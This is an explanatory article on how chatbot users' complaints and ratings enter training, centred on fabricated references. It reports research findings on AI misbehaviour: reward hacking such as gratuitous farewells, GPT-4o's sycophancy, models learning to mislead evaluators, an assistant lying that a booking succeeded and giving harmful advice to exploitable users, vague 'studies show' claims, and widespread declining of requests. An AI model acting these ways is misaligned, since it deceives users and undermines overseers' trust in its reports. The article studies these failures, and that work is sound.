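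If a user has wrongly called a paper fake, the most reliable remedy is to start a new conversation. Pasting the paper's record into the old one is probably the next best. Starting again may also help after a justified complaint, because the false reference stays in the old conversation even after the chatbot retracts it, and the model could copy it into a later answer.

### Carrying a complaint into later conversations

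A new conversation starts without the earlier text unless the program brings some of it back. When Las-Vergnas tested ChatGPT in 2023, it kept no memory of finished conversations. ChatGPT and several other chatbots have since gained two ways to carry text over. Users can write *standing instructions*, such as "give a DOI for every paper", and the chatbot can save notes about the user, a feature usually called *memory*. In both cases, the program adds the stored text only to that user's later conversations, so other users see no effect.

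The effect of a complaint depends heavily on what it tells the model to do. Saying only that the user dislikes broken links doesn't help the model tell which links work. The model might respond by searching more often or by giving fewer links. An instruction to search for every reference, and to say when the search finds none, specifies the action that would fix the problem, but it can work only if the chatbot can search and does so.

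Telling the chatbot it can admit uncertainty could also reduce fabricated references, since models in Naboulsi's experiment cited far less often when given such a prompt. But some of the references they left out may have been real.

Telling models how to handle complaints has had mixed results. Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only if a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. This reduced how often Llama 3.3 70B gave in to users who falsely claimed expertise from 97% to 11%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted corrections from users who claimed expertise and were right, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also gave in less often to both right and wrong users, without getting better at telling them apart. Lee found that a simpler instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B when replies were short.

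A user who writes "don't back down unless I give evidence" may make the chatbot defend both real and fabricated papers more firmly. It would make more sense to have the chatbot look up a disputed title before apologizing for it or defending it.

If a chatbot wrongly saves a note that a paper is fake, that claim could also return in a later conversation. Shnaidman lists assistants with persistent memory among the systems that still need testing, so the size of this effect is unknown. A sensible precaution is to check the saved notes and delete any false claim about a source, since deletion worked far more reliably than retraction in his experiments.

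## How complaints from many users enter training

Saved notes affect only one user, so a complaint can affect other users only if the developer trains a later model on it or changes the product in response. A chatbot with millions of users receives far more reactions than the developer's staff could read, so developers process most of them in bulk.

### From a thumbs-down to a reward model

The product first logs the user's reaction. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta experimented with five signals: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" emoji, a written comment, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Only the written comment can explain what went wrong. A user who clicks thumbs-down under an answer with five references may have found a dead link or may have wanted a shorter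 answer.

The developer then filters the data. Meta removed conversations that failed privacy and safety checks and dropped prompts that closely resembled others. It also adjusted the mix so that no character supplied more than 3% of the conversations. OpenAI says it filtered the training data for GPT-5.5 Instant, which included material from users, for quality and personal information.

Some complaints reflect only one person's taste, such as an objection that a pasta recipe isn't vegan when the user never asked for a vegan one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to pick out the complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. About 48% of the complaints from real conversations met this test. A complaint about a dead link should meet it, because the link is dead for everyone.

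The remaining data need labels. In Meta's project, trained annotators ranked pairs of answers and rewrote poor ones. A developer can also use users' reactions as labels, for example 1 for an answer that received a thumbs-down and 0 for one that did not.

A reward model can learn from either kind of label. With ranked pairs, it gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

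P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices.

When the training data consists of single reactions, such as a thumbs-down, the reward model predicts the probability p that a user will react that way. Its error on an example is −log p if the user did and −log(1 − p) if not. If it predicted a 5% chance of a thumbs-down, the error is 3.0 when the user gives one and 0.05 when the user doesn't, so an unexpected complaint changes the reward model more than the absence of one when none was expected.

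Reactions to single answers are harder to learn from than comparisons, because each one concerns a different answer to a different question. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by keeping one random answer from each pair in a public dataset, labeled as preferred or rejected. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

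### The training objective

The developer next trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the score were the only goal, the assistant could drift toward strange text that happens to score well, because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. Both of these Meta projects therefore penalized the assistant for moving away from its earlier behavior. In its basic form, training tries to maximize

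J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

The terms are as follows:

- x is the conversation so far, and y is the assistant's answer.
- π is the model in training, which gives each possible answer a probability π(y | x).
- r(x, y) is the reward. It is often a weighted combination of several scores, such as one for helpfulness, one for safety and one for users' reactions.
- E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, averaged over the training conversations and the answers the model gives to them.
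- π₀ is the reference model, typically a copy of the assistant from before this stage. Nie and colleagues used a moving average of earlier versions, so their reference shifted gradually.
- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures drift. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the new model favors answers that the old one rarely gave.
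- β sets how much each unit of drift costs.

The best possible solution has a simple form. It multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that an assistant searches before citing in 20% of its answers, and that the reward model scores those answers one point higher than the rest. These are made-up numbers, but they show what β does:

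| β | Share of answers with a search after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

A large β keeps the assistant almost unchanged, while a small one allows the reward to change it much more. The penalty slows an improvement in citing as much as it slows an increase in flattery, so the developer still has to get the reward right.

### One complaint and ten thousand

Training a reward model reduces its average error over all its examples. Han and colleagues used one million examples, so each supplied about a millionth of the average. Even an unexpected complaint, with 60 times the error of an expected silence, would add very little. They didn't measure the effect of removing one reaction from the data, but with so many examples it should be close to zero.

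If users object to 500 of 10,000 answers of some kind, one more objection raises the complaint rate from 5% to 5.01%. If a fault in the product causes another 500 objections, the rate doubles to 10%, and the reward model will probably score that kind of answer lower. The assistant then gets lower rewards for such answers in every conversation used in training, including those with people who never complained.

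Reactions are also rare. Users of the Meta AI chatbot gave a "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, collecting the 100,000 "Love" reactions in Han and colleagues' dataset would take about 100 million messages.

A repeated pattern can change how the assistant behaves even if nobody intended it to. In Han and colleagues' data, messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a Love reaction, and models trained on the reactions began to say goodbye much more often. Filtering can weaken a pattern. A developer that drops near-duplicate prompts, as Meta did, may keep only a few of a thousand complaints about the same question.

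The reward model mostly learns what disliked answers have in common. It is unlikely to store the fact that one particular address is dead, for the same reason that language models recall rarely mentioned papers poorly. A developer would do better to fix that address by updating the search index or blocking the link.

### Early experiments with implicit feedback

Researchers were training chatbots on users' behavior before the current production systems existed. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, had sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. They judged each message only by what the user did next and chose not to use ratings. Signs of a good message included any reply from the user, a reply of at least 20 words, or a reply that sounded joyful.

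For each signal, they trained a small model to predict whether a message would get that response. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted score. Paid raters compared these replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies:

| Signal | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
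| User replied | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 5 words and sounded joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the share of comparisons the new reply won minus the share it lost. The researchers used a language model to check whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time.

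Choosing replies that kept users talking produced more controversial replies without improving quality. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people is one way to get them to answer. Using the joy signal halved the share of controversial replies, though Pang and colleagues note that a bot that avoids controversy might also avoid serious subjects. The choice of signal therefore matters a great deal, even with the same conversations and underlying chatbot.

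### Love reactions as a reward

Han and colleagues applied this idea to Meta AI, a general assistant. They chose the Love reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message, partly because it correlated with users returning. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. A similar increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations don't establish that pleasing answers made people return.

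The reward model predicted how likely an answer was to receive a heart, based on the answer and up to ten earlier turns of conversation. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Its average score for a version of the assistant also predicted the change in Love reactions when users tried that version, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions.

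Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and only the weight on Love differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
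| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. It is still clearly more than chance (95% confidence interval: 19% to 37%). The interval for the 9.7% increase with the smaller weight is just under 1% to 19%, so that weight may have had very little effect.

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but they also report that with the larger weight, the helpfulness score fell by 16% and the rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to 12.7%. With the smaller weight, helpfulness fell by about 4%, which they consider a better balance.

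The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Both Love-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye for no reason, such as when it answered several unclear messages in a row with a farewell. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to produce farewells. This is reward hacking, because farewells go with hearts but don't give users more of what they came for.

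The most important finding for references may be a side remark in the paper's appendix that the finished reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, even though users did give hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. A heart can indicate accuracy only if the user knows or checks the facts, and few people giving a heart to a friendly message are likely to have looked up a citation first.

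### Using reactions only to rank answers

Nie and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion about the same kind of signal. Between January 2024 and April 2025, they produced 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, aiming to increase how often and how much people chatted. Their main reward came from annotators' comparisons. They also trained models to predict users' reactions, but found these unsuitable as a direct reward for four reasons:

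- *Delay.* Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then rewarded the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on thumbs-up therefore favored long answers over useful questions.
- *Friendly endings.* Thumbs-up often came at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, which encouraged flattery.
- *Differences between activities.* The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. The reward model could score well by recognizing the activity without judging the answer.
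- *Earlier messages.* The reward model relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The delay could matter for references too. Before producing a list of sources, a chatbot might ask which years the literature search should cover. If users react only to the list, training on their reactions would discourage the question, even if asking it led to better sources.

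Nie and colleagues ended up using two signals: whether the user continued the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. They used these only to help rank candidate answers. For each prompt, a model wrote several candidates, and the program kept the best one if it scored above a threshold. The assistant later learned to imitate the kept answers. This limits how much the signals can change the assistant, because they only help select among answers that existing models already write.

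Ranking alone does not make training safe. Han and colleagues also trained their model by picking the best of four candidates, but they repeated this for about 10,000 steps and had the updated model write new candidates each time, so small preferences for farewells could build up. The two projects differ mainly in how much influence the user signal had and how long it acted.

A reward model based on user traffic scored answers from version 12 of Meta's character model higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. A reward model based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When Nie and colleagues at Meta tested version 12 on users, the amount that active users chatted fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to score higher on one reward model without pleasing people more. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning. Version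 12's main reward came from annotators, so the failure doesn't show that thumbs-up data in particular caused the problem.

These characters are for entertainment, and the goal was engagement. A research chatbot might get different reactions, for instance from users who open every source. But the delay and the friendly endings come from how people use reaction buttons, so they probably affect other chatbots too.

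### Complaints in users' own words

Written complaints contain more information than a button, but they are hard to collect reliably. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat. They labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Apart from praise, they looked for four kinds of feedback, all of which can occur with references:

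- the user rephrases the request;
- the user says that the answer is wrong without correcting it, as in "that paper doesn't exist";
- the user says what is wrong and how to fix it;
- the user asks for missing information.

In the later parts of conversations, more than half of all user messages contained feedback, mostly negative. But when Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o mini look for feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A developer that used this method would miss most complaints and train on many messages that were not complaints.

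In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users had praised the chatbot for going along with an inappropriate request. Training on praise alone could therefore teach a model to comply with such requests.

Liu, Zhang and Choi also tested whether the content of a complaint improves training. They took 20,000 conversations with complaints from each collection and had GPT-4o mini write a new answer to the user's original request. In one version it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on the new answers. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the results for WildChat, where higher scores are better:

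| New answers written | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| With the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions in MT-Bench and hurt on the complex ones in WildBench. With the other collection, it also hurt on WildBench, and on MT-Bench it helped only Vicuna. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that complaints often reveal wishes the user had not stated. A model trained to guess such wishes may follow a detailed request less closely.

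Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest, and that automatic graders fail to notice the benefit. They had Gemini 3 Flash put an error into good answers to 500 difficult questions, in four different ways. One way was to replace a key name or number with a related but wrong one, much as in a corrupted reference. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with and without feedback about the error. They also tried to improve 1,000 answers that real users had complained about:

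| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

They then looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two answers was better. For real complaints, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% when Qwen had. Some of the remaining verdicts were ties. A developer that relied on such a grader could conclude that complaints are useless and discard the corrections that came from them.

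The figures for inserted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. A language model classified each problem as fixed or not, and its labels agreed well with human ones for inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but poorly for real complaints (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revised answers, not models trained on them, so their results don't directly contradict those of Liu, Zhang and Choi.

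The grading problem is likely to affect references. As a grader, Gemini 3 Flash was 72% accurate on questions where it had needed feedback to fix the error itself, compared with 88% on the others. A grader that can't recall a paper will likewise struggle to tell a correct DOI from a wrong one unless it looks them up.

### Training on the complaint without a reward model

A developer can also skip the reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, rely on the fact that models often improve an answer once they have seen the user's reply to it. Their method runs the model over its original answer twice, once with only the earlier conversation and once with the user's next message added. Each token then gets a score:

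A = log P(token | conversation and next message) − log P(token | conversation)

If the user's message makes a token less likely, the token's score, A, is negative, and training makes the model less likely to produce that token in future, even before anyone complains. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes and adds an explanation, the user objects, and the extra words get negative scores.

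Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on difficult math and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

None of these tests checks references. If a user writes "that link is dead", the method would probably make the model less likely to give that address again. But the message doesn't make the correct address more likely unless the user supplies it, so the model could learn to give fewer links or to invent another address.

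### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' ratings made GPT-4o worse and their complaints then helped reverse the change. GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and 500 million people used the product every week. An update in April added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data.

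The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked good alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so they probably added to the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes a test of the model without the new reward from user ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

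A new reward can weaken the effect of an old one without replacing it. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings reward is added with a weight of 0.1, the candid answer scores higher, 0.83 to 0.69. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.05 to 0.95, even though the main reward for each answer hasn't changed.

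OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rest happened within days:

- On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released the update to all users.
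- Over the weekend, staff monitored early use, including user feedback. By Sunday, April 27, they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.
- Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing text that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects.
- On Monday, April 28, they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users were also complaining publicly by then. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, reports that users found the model obsequious, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". In its accounts, OpenAI describes user feedback as one of several things its staff were watching, so public complaints contributed to the rollback but may not have been its only cause.

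Users' feedback therefore changed ChatGPT in two ways. The ratings went into the reward and changed the model automatically, without anyone deciding that it should flatter people. The complaints went to employees, who interpreted them and brought back the old model. A thumbs-up rates one answer, and a flattering answer can be pleasant to read once, whereas the complaints were about a habit that users noticed over many answers.

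OpenAI promised to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block future launches. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. If the company has kept that promise, it could now hold back a model that fabricated many more references than its predecessor, before any user complained.

### Documented changes to citations and links

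OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT presents sources several times, but it did not give complaints about bad references as a reason. In 2024, it made links more prominent in answers based on web browsing. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI* (2024), the company said this gave answers more context and helped users discover publishers' content. A later update let users limit ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to websites they choose. Android Central's *ChatGPT goes further with focused 'Deep Research' sources, more apps for users* reports that OpenAI presented this as a way to give users more control over a report's accuracy.

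A search of OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* found no change to citations or links that the company attributes to user feedback. The search may have missed an entry, and other developers may have documented such a change. Companies can also act on complaints without announcing it, so finding no such entry is weak evidence that complaints had no influence.

The closest documented case concerns factual errors in general. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The complaints helped OpenAI choose what to test, but the result doesn't show that training on the complaints caused the improvement. The figure also doesn't separate references from other claims.

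## Whether complaints bring better references or only fewer visible errors

Users can complain only about errors they notice. A chatbot trained to avoid complaints can therefore get fewer of them by giving fewer false references or by making its false claims harder to notice. A small calculation shows when each is worthwhile.

### What a reward based on complaints favors

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. A user asks for a source, and the answer earns 1 point if the user is content and loses 1 point if the user complains. A share f of the references is false, users catch a share d of the false ones, and nobody complains about a real one. The chance of a complaint is f·d, so the expected reward is

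(1 − fd)·1 + fd·(−1) = 1 − 2fd

Declining earns 0.2, which is what it would earn if 40% of users complained about getting no reference.

Suppose that half of the references a chatbot recalls from memory are false. Offering references scores 0.9 if users catch 10% of the false ones, far more than declining, but only 0.1 if they catch 90%. Declining scores higher once users catch more than 80% of the false references.

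The chatbot has two other options. It can search first, which in this example cuts the share of false references to 5%. Or it can write "studies show" without naming a study. If half of these vague claims are also false but users catch only 2% of them, the rewards are:

| What the chatbot does | Users catch 10% of false references | Users catch 90% of false references |
|---|---|---|
| Cites from memory | 0.90 | 0.10 |
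| Searches, then cites | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Declines | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Writes "studies show" | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When users rarely check references, searching adds only 0.09 to the reward. If the developer also deducts 0.1 for the extra time and cost of a search, guessing from memory earns more reward than searching. When users usually check, searching adds 0.81, so frequent checking creates a strong incentive for better references.

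But in both columns, the vague claim beats citing from memory and declining, and it also beats searching when users usually check. In the right-hand column, it loses its lead over searching once another 3.5% of users complain about getting no source. Users who explicitly asked for a paper probably complain much more often than that, so the incentive to be vague should be greatest when the user didn't ask for sources.

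Complaints can fall because the chatbot searches and checks more, because it has stopped offering references, or because it now makes claims that are harder to check.

### Feedback that rewards appearance

One experiment shows how people can become worse at catching a model's errors while its accuracy stays about the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a stand-in for human judgment. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In another, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, so they had a reason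 to look for errors.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%. The question-answering models invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator gave them as a reason to agree.

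When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem seems to have been the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. But the models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were not checking references. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards cause models to fabricate references is "possibly, but not proven".

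Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

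The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings, but it began to deceive users more subtly, talking them out of booking by asking, for instance, whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

In a different setting, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful advice. The assistant learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice mainly to them. A chatbot trained on complaints could conceivably learn to be careful only with people who check references, but the experiment didn't involve references, and a language model played the users, following prompts that made some of them exploitable. The results show that such training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does in real products, although the GPT-4o episode suggests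 that real ratings can also reward the wrong behavior.

Later work points to the timing of feedback as part of the problem. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from the customer. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after the customer had found out more about whether the product met the stated requirement. A larger model played the customer during training, and 200 people then tried the two versions:

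| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both until they learned the outcome. With a reference, users learn part of the outcome by opening the link, so a thumbs-up given before then is like an immediate rating, while a complaint about a dead link is more like a later one.

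The same group tested how training on immediate ratings changed the assistant's claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. An AI judge also found 26.8% more "weasel words", such as "studies suggest", and 55.6% more unverified claims after training. These two figures are rough, because people often disagreed about which answers contained such language.

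This supports only part of the prediction about vagueness. The assistant became vaguer, but it also made specific false claims much more often, probably because customers couldn't check them before giving a rating. After training, weasel words no longer measurably worsened customers' decisions, but unverified claims still did.

People also judge citations partly by what they can see. In *Search Arena* (2025), users of search chatbots preferred answers with more references. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that researchers slightly preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider variety of sources. The different audiences may explain the conflict. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, expert judges also marked down answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, which a reader can spot without opening any sources. Hou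 and colleagues didn't measure whether the cited works existed or supported the text, so their results don't show whether the judges also punished false references.

### Unsupported claims in place of references

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2026), Davis and Mahmoud generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, varying how strictly the prompt required citations. A program looked up the references in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without requirements more often contained unsupported claims about concepts. Counting only bad references would favor the documents written without requirements, even though their claims could be just as poorly supported.

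The test is small, averaging nine documents per system. "Invalid or inconsistent" covers corrupted references as well as fabricated ones, and the three databases may lack some books and web pages. Davis and Mahmoud changed the prompts, not the feedback used in training. Their results show that a model can produce either kind of error, but not that complaints cause it to switch from one to the other.

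A larger test suggests that the type of requirement matters more than its strictness. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* put 144 questions to four older models under five different prompts and checked the 17,443 references they gave from memory. A program could confirm 38% of Claude Sonnet's references when the prompt asked for five, 47.5% when it asked for a survey of the field with eight, and 12% when it asked for five from a narrow range of recent years.

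Almost all the references in that last test had a year within the range, and only 1.5% of Claude's fell outside it. The model met the date requirement, which a reader can check at a glance, but failed the one that takes a lookup. A chatbot without search could respond similarly to a complaint such as "these papers are too old" by putting newer dates on papers that don't exist.

Another prompt told the models not to claim access to memorized training documents. They then gave fewer DOIs, and the paper describes errors moving from "obviously wrong" to "hard to tell". Its figures for Claude don't quite show that, because the share of references classed as fabricated rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.5%. The unresolved share also rose, from 46.2% to 48.7%, while the confirmed share fell from 38.1% to 34.9%. If anything, real references became harder to confirm, but Claude's change could be due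 to chance.

### Automatic checks as a reward

Complaints about dead links are more reliable than most feedback because they are easy to verify. A developer needs human judgment to decide whether an answer is biased or badly argued, but a program can test a link in seconds. The developer can then discard mistaken complaints and test links that nobody complained about. A program can look up cited papers in much the same way.

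If a program checks every reference, the share of false ones caught no longer depends on users. In the calculation above, d rises to nearly 1, so citing from memory scores about 0, declining scores 0.2 and searching scores 0.9. Rao and colleagues used their link checker to correct answers as models wrote them, but a developer could also use one as the reward in training.

Goyal tried this with references from memory in a 2026 course project at Stanford. *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Goyal) describes training Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, with a program that looked up each reference in Crossref and OpenAlex. The reward for an answer with N references was

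R = (valid − 2·invalid)/N − 0.1·u

where u is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references received −1. At the best point in training, the share of references that failed the check had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number that passed had risen by 71%.

Goyal set the score of −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing, but it was too generous. If a share p of references passes the check and every sentence has a citation, the expected reward is

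p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

The reward is above −1 only when more than a third of the references pass. The model's pass rate was 14.5% before training and 23.3% at its best, which gives rewards of about −1.56 and −1.30. It would have scored better by never citing anything. It still gave nearly eight references per answer, probably because it rarely or never tried an answer without references during training, so there were no such answers to reinforce. A model that already sometimes declines to give references could easily have learned to stop citing under the same reward.

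Training also cut the share of references with a DOI from 54% to 14%. Goyal interprets this as more careful citing, since an invented DOI can lead to the wrong paper. But the checker penalized references whose DOI opened a paper with a different title, so some of the improvement may come from omitting wrong DOIs for real papers rather than from better recall of papers. Rechecking the untrained model's references with their DOIs removed would show how much. Omitting a wrong DOI is better than giving it, but without DOIs readers lose the quickest way to check a reference.

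The reward depended only on whether a paper existed, not whether it was relevant. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Model size also mattered more than this training, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a failure rate of 68.5% without it. Goyal tested only 40 questions and trained each model from a single random starting point, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

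A model trained to search for papers doesn't have to recall them from memory. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to find the paper that a passage cites. The model has five actions in which to search, read and answer, and it must choose a paper it has retrieved, so it can't fabricate one. Training rewards it for picking the paper that the passage's author cited. This is better than rewarding it for citing any paper that exists, though other papers may support the passage equally well and authors sometimes cite the wrong one.

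An automatic reward can also discourage vague claims. The citation reward in *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, splits each report into claims, and a language model judges whether the cited text supports each one. A claim without a citation gets no credit if the judge decides it needs one, so "studies show" without a source earns no more than a claim whose source doesn't support it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward, with 60% of the weight on the content of the citations and 40% on their structure.

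Developers still have to prevent models from gaming these checks. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, penalizes reports that cite the same few sources repeatedly and limits the number of different references, typically to between two and five. Without such limits, a model could earn rewards by adding citations that contribute nothing.

These experiments show that developers can reward better references directly, but none used complaints from real users. The closest evidence from deployed chatbots is still OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that GPT-5.5 Instant had improved on conversations users had flagged, reported in Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). But OpenAI also describes the new model's answers as "tighter". Shorter answers usually contain fewer claims, so the number of inaccurate claims can fall even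 if the share that are wrong stays the same. OpenAI's figure doesn't separate the effect of making fewer claims from that of making more accurate ones.

### What users lose when a chatbot declines

Claude Opus 4.8, a released model, declined about half of the requests in the test by Topaz and colleagues, though nothing shows that complaints caused this. Complaints about false references push models toward declining, while the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize push them toward guessing, and too much of either is bad for users.

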